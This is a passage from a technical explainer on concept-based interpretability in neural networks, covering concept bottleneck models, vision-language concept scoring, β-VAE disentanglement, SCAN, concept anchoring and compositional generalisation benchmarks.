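Here $E$ is the excess error, the part that more training data could remove, and the bottleneck is trained independently. The number of concepts is $k$, the number of inputs is $d$, and $r$ is the variance of the concept noise divided by that of the answer noise. If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and the concept noise has a tenth of the variance of the answer noise, the bottleneck's excess error is at most 18% of the standard model's. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and people can label them more reliably than the answer.

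### What corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues tested interventions using a program, instead of a human expert, to look up true concept values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate of the three, although it had been slightly less accurate than the others without corrections. This is consistent with its final part having been trained on true concept values.

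Corrections didn't always help. In a joint model for knees with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the units no longer matched their labels well. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was a single linear layer than when it was a three-layer network, even though the two had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. High accuracy on the task and the concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that corrections will work.

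On the birds, the program corrected related concepts as a group, since a person would name the colour of a wing rather than answer a separate question about every colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups, partly because the program chose the groups at random. In the sequential and joint models, $f$ received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "yes". The team used the 95th percentile of the unit's values on the training images for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". A joint model that passed probabilities to $f$ responded better to corrections, but without them it misidentified 22.4% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed scores.

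These results likely overstate how well human experts would do, because the program never mistook one colour for another and the labels treated all birds of a species as alike. Knab and colleagues found that studies of interventions with real users were still scarce in 2026. Researchers have made corrections more efficient. Some methods select the concepts that a person should check. Others update related concepts after a correction, for example by lowering the value for "blue" when a person raises the value for "red". A third approach stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar images.

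Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts make a network less dependent on backgrounds. They pasted the birds onto new scenes so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then reassigned the places for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottlenecks did better but still misidentified between 48% and 50%. An attribute such as black wings belongs to several species, so it appears against several backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

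### When the concept list is incomplete

Suppose the rule accepts only large red squares, but people have labelled only colour and shape. A bottleneck whose units represent only "red" and "square" can't distinguish large red squares from small ones. Several variants recover the lost accuracy by giving the final part of the network more information.

*Concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the single number for each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each concept, the network computes two embeddings from the image, $e^{+}$ for the concept's presence and $e^{-}$ for its absence, along with a probability $p$ that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

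$$e = p\,e^{+} + (1-p)\,e^{-}$$

Correcting the probability of red to 1 replaces the mixture with $e^{+}$ alone. Because both embeddings depend on the image, they can also encode the size of the square, and the network can follow the full rule. But a person inspecting the model sees only the probabilities for red and square, so an explanation built from them would leave out size.

The separate embedding for absence addresses another weakness of ordinary bottlenecks. Knab and colleagues point out that a concept value of zero can mean that the concept is absent, that there is little evidence for it, or that nobody can tell. In the bird experiment, for example, Koh and colleagues entered 0 both for attributes a bird visibly lacked and for attributes of body parts hidden from view.

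Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much of the accuracy of concept embedding models depends on information outside the displayed probabilities. With one set of concept labels per species, a concept embedding model identified 76.9% of birds and a joint bottleneck 72.6%. A linear classifier trained to name the species from the embedding model's concept probabilities alone reached 69.7%, while a similar classifier given the embeddings reached 75.0%.

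The gap was wider with the original labels for each photograph. The embedding model identified 67.5% of birds and the bottleneck 58.2%, but the embedding model's probabilities alone were enough to identify only 52.2%. Its advantage over the bottleneck came from information that a person reading the probabilities would not see.

A *residual side channel* is a simpler way to add missing information. It gives the image a second route to the decision that bypasses the concepts:

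$$\text{score} = 4 \cdot \text{red} + 4 \cdot \text{square} - 6 + r(x)$$

The extra term $r(x)$ can supply the size of the square, but training may also make it respond to colour. Suppose it contributes $-2$ for the dim photograph because so little red is visible. Correcting red to 1 now raises the score only to $-0.4$ and the probability to 0.40, so the network still rejects the square. Koh and colleagues warned of this problem in 2020 and suggested restricting the extra term during training so that it can't duplicate the named concepts.

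Interventions fail if the decision doesn't pass through the concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict concepts and species separately from the same layers. It misidentified 16.2% of birds, fewer than any of their bottleneck models did, but correcting one of its concepts didn't change the species it named.

### Taking concepts from a vision-language model

Labelling is expensive. CUB has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, which makes about 3.7 million labels, and the people who supplied them were not even bird experts. Many newer bottlenecks avoid this work by using a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns an image into a vector $h$ and a phrase into a vector $t$ in the same space. The cosine similarity

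$$s = \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

is high when the two point in nearly the same direction. Comparing an image with the phrase "a red object" therefore gives a rough value for red without any images labelled for colour.

The *post-hoc concept bottleneck*, published by Yüksekgönül, Wang and Zou in 2023, starts from a trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. The method takes a list of concepts, for example from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, and finds a direction for each. The direction can come from CLIP's vector for the concept's name or from labelled examples, as with a concept activation vector. The model measures how far the image's representation extends along each direction and passes the results to a linear classifier, the only part that needs training on the task.

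The *label-free concept bottleneck*, which Oikarinen and colleagues also published in 2023, can use an image network that has no connection to language. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and CLIP scores every training image for each concept. A new layer on top of the image network then learns to reproduce those scores, and a final linear layer learns to make the decision from them. A related method called LaBo uses a language model to generate many candidate concepts, then selects a smaller set, scoring a candidate lower the more it repeats what the set already contains.

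Knab and colleagues separate two jobs that these methods automate: choosing the concepts and their meanings, and linking each concept to patterns in images. Either can go wrong. A language model may list features that a species doesn't have, and CLIP may give a high score to a phrase that doesn't fit the picture. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of an Acadian flycatcher, an olive-green bird with whitish underparts. One of the three concepts that CLIP scored highest was a black V on a bright yellow or grey breast. Designers who use CLIP save the cost of labels but rely on a model that may recognise the concepts poorly.

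### Accuracy in 2026

Research on these models has grown quickly. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of its papers deal only with images, and most use a linear final layer. Zhong and colleagues compared the accuracy of several methods that use CLIP, whereas the survey doesn't rank methods by accuracy. Their table includes two methods, ResCBM and HybridCBM, that learn extra concept vectors to fill gaps in the list of concepts. HybridCBM also tries to translate these vectors into words. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

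| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features, no concepts | 97.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| Post-hoc | 97.0% | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc with residual side channel | 97.4% | 83.6% | 57.7% |
| Label-free | 86.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| LaBo | 97.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| ResCBM | 97.8% | 85.2% | 82.1% |
| HybridCBM | 97.9% | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| CoAt-CBM | 98.5% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

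CoAt-CBM is Zhong and colleagues' own method, so independent researchers still need to confirm its lead. For each concept, it learns which parts of the image to weigh most heavily, and its training raises the scores of concepts that belong to the image's class relative to the others. Its results suggest that a bottleneck no longer has to reduce accuracy, even on birds. By contrast, the side channel raised the post-hoc method's accuracy on birds by only 1.5 points. Comparisons like this one can also favour models with more concepts, which are often more accurate but harder to read.

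The most accurate models did not always have the most suitable concepts. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, whether the highest-scoring concepts suited each picture. On birds, it rated 59% of LaBo's concepts as suitable but only 36% of HybridCBM's, although HybridCBM identified more birds correctly. The figure for CoAt-CBM was 72%. When the team removed the part of CoAt-CBM's training that compares concept scores with one another, accuracy hardly changed, at 88.5%, but the share of concepts rated suitable fell to 38%. GPT-4o can misjudge pictures, but its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

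Bird accuracy is also a doubtful measure because a network can identify birds using information other than the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the 112 original concept labels for each photograph, without the image, and the best of them identified only 37.5% of the birds. A bottleneck could do better than this, because the labels contain mistakes and a photograph shows shades that a yes-or-no label can't record. But one that uses the same concepts and identifies more than 70% of birds is probably getting much of its information from elsewhere. Species-level labels make this easy to miss, because a network can score perfectly on them by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes, including the colour of legs that the photograph doesn't show. These labels disagree with the labels for individual photographs in about 18% of cases, often because the body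 part is out of sight.

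## Can a network learn concepts from few labels or none?

Taking concepts from a vision-language model is one way to avoid labelling every image, and researchers have looked for others. Some train a network on unlabelled images and hope that it will store properties such as colour and size in separate places, so that people can name them afterwards. Others label a few examples and use them to set where the network stores one chosen concept.

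### Separating factors without labels

A factor of variation is anything that differs from image to image, such as an object's colour, size or position. *Disentanglement* means representing each factor in its own part of the latent space. The best-known method for doing this without labels is β-VAE, which a DeepMind team introduced in 2017. It builds on the autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training needs no labels because the original image is the correct answer.

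A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) adds noise in the middle. For each latent number $z_i$, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. β-VAE adjusts both parts of the network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

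The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. It is the log of the probability that the decoder gives to the original image $x$, averaged over the noise. The second term is a penalty. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ lies from a fixed reference $p(z)$, in which every latent number follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For bell curves, it equals

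$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

If a latent number has mean 0 and spread 1 for every image, its penalty is zero, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. To send information, the encoder has to move the mean or shrink the spread, and both raise the penalty. A mean of 1.5 with a spread of 0.1, for instance, gives a penalty of about 2.9 units. The factor $\beta$ multiplies this penalty. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a higher value pushes the network to send less information.

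Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, explain why limiting the information a network stores might lead it to separate the factors. Noise makes the decoder confuse images with nearby latent positions, so the network benefits from placing similar images close together. It also benefits from storing position more precisely than rotation, because an error in position makes more pixels wrong. The encoder sets the noise separately for each latent number. If position and rotation were mixed across the same two numbers, the network couldn't store one precisely and the other roughly, so it does better to keep them apart.

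Burgess and colleagues tested part of this explanation with a model that received the true factors of dSprites images but could pass on only a limited amount of information about them. When the limit was low, the model transmitted only position. As the limit rose, it added size, then shape and finally rotation. They then trained a β-VAE on coloured dSprites while gradually raising its information limit. Of its ten latent numbers, two encoded vertical and horizontal position, one each encoded size, shape and rotation, three encoded colour, and two carried almost no information. As evidence, they showed that changing one number at a time visibly changed one property of the rebuilt picture.

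Together, the three colour numbers located a colour, but none of them meant "red", and a person would still have to decide which region to call red. The order in which the network learns factors also depends on how many pixels they affect, which may not match their importance to people. A high $\beta$ can make the network discard small details. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which β-VAE effectively switched off some latent numbers while others kept carrying information. FactorVAE, a related method that directly penalises statistical dependence between the latent numbers, reorganised the latent space without switching off latent numbers.

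### Why images alone can't identify the factors

Better training on unlabelled images can't remove the need for assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that if the true factors behind a set of images are statistically independent, variables that each mix all of those factors can produce the same images with the same frequencies.

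The idea is easiest to see with two factors, hue $z_1$ and size $z_2$, measured on scales where each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This is a rotation combined with a reflection. Two independent bell curves form a perfectly round cloud of points, which looks the same afterwards, so the new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A second image generator could start from $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, convert them back into hue and size, and draw the same pictures. But changing $\hat z_1$ alone would alter both hue and size. A learning method trained only on the pictures can't determine which generator made them, and any representation it learns that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other.

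The full proof extends this to other independent distributions. It stretches the scale of each factor separately until the factor follows a bell curve, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all the factors, and then undoes the stretching:

$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$$

Here $g$ makes each factor uniform between 0 and 1, $h$ converts the uniform values to ones that follow a bell curve, and $A$ mixes them. Infinitely many choices of $A$ have no zero entries, and each gives a different set of mixed factors.

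The theorem leaves room for β-VAE to succeed, but it shows that any success depends on assumptions built into the method and on data that fit them. One such assumption comes from the separate noise on each latent number. As Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Rolinek and colleagues showed in 2019 that this noise lines up the latent numbers with the directions in which the data vary most. Zietlow and colleagues added in 2021 that this separates the true factors only if those factors match those directions. A person naturally separates hue from size, but the images alone don't guarantee that a network will do the same.

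The practical results were discouraging too. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using β-VAE and five related methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random starts per strength. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the random start, which often led a model with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

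The study also could not identify the good runs without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how well a model rebuilt its images, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time. So even if a method trains without labels, people may need labels to find a model that worked. The study also found no reliable sign that disentangled representations let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. Whether they help with unseen combinations of concepts is a separate question.

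### Attaching words to the factors

The Symbol-Concept Association Network, or *SCAN* (Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues, 2017), uses labels only after a β-VAE has learned to represent images by factors such as colour and shape. It treats a concept as a set of requirements on some of these factors. "Red square" fixes colour and shape but leaves size and position free.

SCAN learns these requirements by comparing examples. A second VAE takes in a symbol $y$, such as the code for "red", and produces a distribution $q(z_y \mid y)$ over the same latent numbers that the β-VAE uses for images. Apart from the usual two terms of a VAE, which here apply to the symbol, its training includes the penalty

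$$\lambda\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_x \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_y \mid y)\big)$$

where $x$ is an example image and $z_x$ its latent numbers. The penalty is large if an example lies where the symbol's distribution has little probability, so the distribution has to spread out until it covers all the examples. If every example of "red" is red but the sizes vary, the distribution stays narrow for colour and becomes wide for size.

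The order of the two distributions matters because, when it is reversed, the symbol's distribution can settle on one typical example and ignore the others. In the tests by Higgins and colleagues, the reversed version produced pictures that matched their descriptions well but varied too little in features the descriptions didn't specify.

In one experiment, a network learned the concept "cyan wall" from fifteen images, shown in three groups of five that became progressively more varied. The concept fixed six latent variables after the first group, four after the second, and only two after the third, which encoded the wall's hue and brightness. Until the examples varied enough, the network treated accidental similarities between them as part of the concept. A few labels are therefore enough only if the labelled images differ in everything except the concept.

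SCAN also learns three operations for combining concepts:

| Operation | Effect on the requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Joins them | "red" AND "square" gives "red square" |
| IN COMMON | Keeps the shared ones | "red square" IN COMMON "red circle" gives "red" |
| IGNORE | Removes some | "red square" IGNORE "square" gives "red" |

The three operations do not include "or" or "not". A small additional network learned each one from ten instructions, with 20 example images per instruction. Its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a fixed formula for merging the distributions.

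The main test used pictures of a virtual room that contained a hat, a suitcase or an ice lolly. The object, wall and floor could each have one of 16 colours. SCAN learned from 133 of 18,883 possible descriptions, with ten images each, and then drew pictures for 50 new ones. A separate classifier checked whether the pictures matched the descriptions. Because some colours are hard to tell apart, a colour counted as correct if it was among the classifier's three best guesses. The table compares SCAN with versions built on more entangled image representations, and with JMVAE, a rival model that learns images and symbols together.

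| | Accuracy from a new description | Accuracy from combining known concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, β = 53 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| More entangled, β = 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| More entangled, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| More entangled, β = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| JMVAE | 0.68 | 0.61 |

This looks like good evidence that disentangled factors let a network learn to name concepts from few labels. Locatello and colleagues doubted that disentanglement was the reason for earlier successes of this kind, including SCAN's. The comparison across values of $\beta$ partly answers this doubt, but $\beta$ also changes how much information the network keeps and how smoothly it arranges images. The room was also a favourable case, because its designers varied a few clear factors independently.

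SCAN learned many of the 40 labelled attributes in photographs of celebrities, but could not learn those, such as sideburns, for which the β-VAE had found no factor. Concepts built from disentangled factors can still pick up bias from their examples. SCAN came to associate "attractive" mainly with young white women because the labels followed that pattern.

### Deciding in advance where "red" goes

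With β-VAE, people have to find out after training where the network represents colour. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) describes *concept anchoring*, in which the designer chooses a concept's position in latent space before training, and training moves the concept there. Training also determines the positions of the other concepts, which the designer leaves open.

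Their test network doesn't process pictures. Its input is a single colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and its task is to reproduce that colour. The encoder has one hidden layer of 16 units and produces four latent numbers $z$. The network then divides them by their overall length:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Every colour now lies on the surface of a sphere in four dimensions, so only its direction matters. The dot product $\hat z \cdot \hat v$ of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

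Training minimises the squared error of the reproduced colour plus several further losses. The separation loss stops colours from crowding together. For a batch of $B$ colours, it is

$$\Omega_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(\hat z^{(i)} \cdot \hat z^{(j)}\big)^{100}$$

The high power limits its effect to pairs that lie almost on the same line. A pair with a product of 0.99 contributes about 0.37, but one with a product of 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003.

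The anchor loss applies only to colours labelled "red" and pulls them towards the chosen direction $\hat v_{\text{red}} = (1, 0, 0, 0)$:

$$\Omega_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \hat z \cdot \hat v_{\text{red}}$$

Some concepts need more room than a single direction. The hues form a circle, for example, so Fraser and Wielopolski used a subspace loss to keep vivid colours within the first two dimensions:

$$\Omega_{\text{subspace}} = \hat z_3^2 + \hat z_4^2$$

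This loss applied only to colours labelled "vibrant", about 108 in each run. The hues formed a colour wheel, with red at the chosen point. The vibrant labels made the latent space easier to view, but red could be anchored and suppressed without them.

On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples, or about 0.09%, carried the label "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable, because a formula gave pure red the label only 8% of the time and similar shades less often. This implies that about 15 of the 83 labels fell on pure red. But the samples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours, so the network saw each colour nearly 190 times. The 0.09% figure therefore makes the labels look scarcer than they were, and it is little guide to how many a network would need for photographs.

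### Removing red, and losing cyan

To test whether the network used the anchored direction, Fraser and Wielopolski removed it in two ways. *Suppression* changes the latent numbers while the network runs and leaves its weights alone:

$$\hat z' = \hat z - \alpha\,(\hat z \cdot \hat v_{\text{red}})\,\hat v_{\text{red}}, \qquad \alpha = \max(0,\ \hat z \cdot \hat v_{\text{red}})$$

For pure red at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, this leaves only zeros. The decoder then has to fall back on its default output. If that were middle grey, the error for red would be

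$$\frac{1}{3}\big[(1-0.5)^2 + (0-0.5)^2 + (0-0.5)^2\big] = 0.25$$

The measured error was 0.284, and red came out as dark grey. Lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected to two decimal places. The measured error could exceed 0.25 because that figure comes from a guess about the decoder's default and is not a limit.

*Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero all the weights that produce or read the first latent number. This removed red, but also cyan.

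| Increase in error | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored network, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchored network, weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Isolated network, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isolated network, weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel. Red was at $+1$ in the first dimension, and cyan ended up near $-1$. Suppression acts only on positive values, because $\alpha$ is zero for colours on the opposite side, so it did not change cyan. Ablation deletes the whole dimension, including its negative values. The labels had put red in the right place, but nothing had kept other colours out of that dimension.

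Ablation also acts before the network rescales the latent numbers to unit length, which explains the size of the error. Suppose the encoder turns red into $(3, 0.02, -0.01, 0.01)$. Setting the first number to zero leaves only small values, which rescaling enlarges to about $(0, 0.82, -0.41, 0.41)$. The decoder then receives a strong signal for some unrelated colour. If that colour were random, the expected error for red would be one third, close to the measured value.

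The isolated network in the table was a second design that reserved the first dimension for red. It had five latent numbers, which gave the other colours more room, and two additional losses that applied to every sample:

$$\hat z_1^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\ -\hat z_1)$$

The first loss pushed all colours out of red's dimension, and the second pushed them away from its negative end. Early in training, these losses were strong enough to clear the dimension. The anchor loss then outweighed them and pulled red back in. After that, ablation removed red and left cyan intact.

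These tests show that the decoder depends on the anchored direction, which a probe would not show. They also show why a designer should check what else a concept's dimension represents. In the first network, a value of $-1$ in the "red" dimension meant cyan rather than merely "not red".

The network is tiny, with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, and colour is an unusually easy domain because similar colours already have similar input numbers and a formula can supply the labels. Fraser and Wielopolski also had to vary the strengths of the losses during training, using schedules they tuned by hand, because they found no fixed strengths that worked.

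They trained 60 networks for each experiment and reported detailed results for one, chosen mainly by how closely the damage to each colour followed its similarity to red. This choice matters little for suppression, where the fit between damage and similarity, measured by $R^2$ (1 is perfect), averaged 0.95 over all 60 runs and varied by only 0.02. For ablation in the isolated network, the fit averaged 0.86 and varied by 0.15, but the chosen network scored 0.98. Scoring the runs also required knowing how similar every test colour was to red, which is far more information than 83 labels provide. Locatello and colleagues had also found that choosing a good model needs many labels, even if training needs few or none.

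### Colour in the latent spaces of image generators

Large networks trained on photographs provide evidence that colour can emerge without labels outside such small tests. Many text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, create an image in the latent space of a VAE and then decode it into pixels. These VAEs are trained with $\beta$ around one millionth, which puts almost no pressure on the latent numbers to separate. Their latent space is a coarse grid laid over the picture, with 4 to 32 numbers, called channels, at each position.

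Santamaria and colleagues encoded photographs, added the same amount to one channel of the encoding at every position, and decoded the result. The picture changed colour in a consistent direction while its content stayed the same. They found this without fitting a probe, both in five widely used VAEs and in smaller autoencoders they trained themselves. Larger changes also altered edges and textures, so the channels that carry colour also contain some spatial detail.

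A channel usually shifted several colours at once, and different channels could have similar effects. But a standard statistical method, applied to the colour changes each channel caused, found three underlying directions: brightness, roughly red to green, and roughly blue to yellow. In the autoencoders with only three channels, the channels lined up with these directions by themselves.

The likely reason is that in photographs of natural scenes, the amounts of red, green and blue light tend to rise and fall together. The most efficient way to remove this overlap uses the same three directions, which also resemble those of early human colour vision. When Santamaria and colleagues approximated each encoder by a single matrix, the patterns with the strongest effect on it were light–dark and opponent-colour patterns (red against green, or blue against yellow). For colour, natural images therefore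 seem to provide the kind of structure that any method without labels must rely on, according to the impossibility theorem. They may not provide it for "square", and the colour directions still don't mark where red ends and orange begins.

The directions are precise enough to help FLUX produce exact colours. On a test that specifies colours by numerical code, FLUX alone produced the right colour in 5.9% of cases, FLUX with the best earlier add-on in 52.0%, and FLUX steered along these directions in 81.2%. On a second set of colours, the earlier add-on did slightly better than steering, at 48.0% against 43.2%.

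Changing a channel everywhere tints the whole picture, but an explanation usually concerns the colour of a particular object. Santamaria and colleagues recoloured one object by changing the latent numbers only in the region it occupied. The β-VAE for coloured dSprites avoided this problem because each image contained a single shape, so one set of colour numbers was enough. A representation of a red square beside a blue circle also has to record which colour belongs to which shape.

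## Do learned concepts carry over to new combinations?

A network that learned "red" from squares and circles should also recognise it in a triangle. *Compositional generalisation* means correctly handling new combinations of concepts that each appeared in training. Concept explanations depend on it, because three colour words and three shape words can describe nine kinds of image only if each word keeps its meaning in every combination.

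To test whether learned concepts carry over to new combinations, researchers list every combination of concept values (the *concept space*), train a network on some of them and score it on the rest. With $k$ concepts of $n$ values each, there are $n^k$ combinations, so two concepts with three values each give nine combinations.

### When five combinations settle the other four

Suppose the network's score for "accept" is always the sum of a colour part and a shape part:

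$$\text{score}(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = a_{\text{colour}} + b_{\text{shape}}$$

Changing red to green then changes the score by the same amount for every shape, so the score of a green circle follows from three other scores:

$$\text{green circle} = \text{green square} + \text{red circle} - \text{red square}$$

The formula $4 \cdot \text{red} + 4 \cdot \text{square} - 6$, which accepts only red squares, is a sum of this kind. It gives 2 for a red square and −2 for both a green square and a red circle. Adding the scores of the green square and the red circle and subtracting that of the red square gives a green circle's score, $-2 - 2 - 2 = -6$, so the network rejects green circles even though it was never trained on one. All the squares and all the red shapes make up five combinations, and training on these fixes the scores of the other four in the same way.

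In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give the general count as $1 + k(n-1)$ for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each. This is one starting combination, plus one for each further value of each concept. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, 28 combinations could be enough to determine all 1,000.

In practice, training images have labels rather than exact scores, which weakens the guarantee. Labels are enough for the rule "accept only red squares", because the sum of two negative scores minus a positive one is always negative. But for "accept if red or square", all five training combinations belong to the accepted group, so a network could learn to accept everything, including green circles, which it should reject.

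The choice of combinations matters as much as their number. If a network scores an image by adding a part for its shape and a part for its colour, training it only on red squares, green circles and blue triangles does not determine the scores of the other six combinations. Raising the part for "square" by 10 and lowering the part for "red" by 10 leaves the red square's score unchanged but raises the green square's by 10, so the green square could have any score. Training on five combinations can also leave scores undetermined. If the training set contains red and green squares, red and green circles, and blue triangles, the blue triangles share neither colour nor shape with the other images, so the score of a blue square is not determined.

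The sum also fails if colour and shape interact, so that the effect of a colour depends on the shape. Suppose a rule accepts red circles and green squares but rejects red squares and green circles. Under the sum, the two accepted scores have the same total as the two rejected ones, so the four scores can't all fall on the correct side of zero. A network can still learn the rule by adjusting the score of each combination separately, but training doesn't determine the adjustment for a combination missing from the training data. Factors can also interact in the pictures themselves. For example, a quarter turn changes how a triangle looks but leaves a square unchanged.

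### Early hopes and negative results

Disentanglement seemed a natural way to get this kind of generalisation. If colour and shape have separate places in the latent space, a new combination only needs a familiar colour and a familiar shape. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that a model retrained without certain kinds of handwritten digit, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, could still reconstruct them.

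In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues tested three classes of variational autoencoder, the family that includes β-VAE, on simple synthetic images. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), they found that disentanglement made networks easier to interpret and helped them learn some later tasks from fewer examples, but did not improve generalisation. They suggested that disentanglement might be necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. Their follow-up suggested that the difficulty lay in interactions between factors. As *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model could be highly disentangled on familiar images and still fail on new combinations of interacting factors.

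In 2022, Schott and colleagues extended the negative results to networks trained with labels, and to factor values outside the training range. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that many design features researchers had expected to help networks generalise were not enough.

### A test of more than 5,000 networks

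Camposampiero and colleagues argue that earlier studies are hard to compare because their test images differed in how closely they resembled the training set. They describe a test's difficulty with a number $c$, the fewest concept values that any test image shares with its closest training image.

Suppose the concepts are colour, shape and size. At $c = 2$, a network might have to recognise a small blue cube after seeing small orange cubes, large blue cubes and small blue spheres. It could succeed even if it treated "small cube" as a single unit, because it has seen small cubes in another colour. At $c = 1$, the training set also lacks some pairs of values, such as small cubes of any colour, so the network has to separate size from shape. At $c = 3$, the training set contains every combination, and at $c = 0$, the test includes values missing from training.

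The team trained more than 5,000 networks on six collections of images, most of them computer-generated. Every training image had a label for each relevant concept. The networks included convolutional networks, transformers and networks already trained on ImageNet. An answer counted as correct only if every concept was right, so a network that got each of five concepts right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 59%.

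Almost every network was perfect on familiar combinations. On dSprites and a similar collection of 3D shapes, most were also close to perfect at $c = 2$ and above, but they struggled at $c = 1$. In the other collections, the difference between $c = 1$ and higher values was less clear, and some networks had trouble even with the easier combinations. Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than those starting from random weights, and training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't solve the problem. The first part of a concept bottleneck model learns from the same kind of labels, so high concept accuracy on familiar combinations is weak evidence that its concepts will carry over to new ones.

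The number $c$ doesn't capture everything that matters about a training set. In the nine-image example, the five well-chosen combinations and the set of red squares, green circles and blue triangles both give $c = 1$, because every unseen combination shares one value with a training image. But only the five combinations provide enough information to determine the remaining combinations.

### Keeping the concepts apart during training

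A separate network for each concept did much better than one network for all of them, but it multiplies the number of weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed *Attribute Invariant Networks*, which separate only the first layer. For each concept $i$, the network computes

$$f_i(x) = g_i\big(m(h_i(x))\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is a small encoder used only for concept $i$, $m$ is a large middle part that all concepts share, and $g_i$ is a small final layer that gives the answer. Correcting a mistake about colour changes the colour encoder and the shared part but not the shape encoder, whereas in an ordinary network it changes the same early weights that serve shape.

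The table shows the percentage of test images with unseen combinations for which each design, based on ResNet-18, got every concept right.

| | One ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional weights | none | 6–16% | 300–600% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (shapes from visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
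| Cars3D (car models) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (simple 3D objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Across all six collections, the new design scored about 23 percentage points higher than the ordinary network. Compared with separate networks, it reduces the number of weights more than the amount of computation, because the shared part has to process each concept's signal separately. The design separates the concepts' training updates but not their answers, so changing an object's colour can still change the network's answer about its shape. Camposampiero and colleagues don't claim to rule this out. Even with fully separate networks, between 24% and 53% of the answers in the table were wrong.

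### What a successful representation must look like

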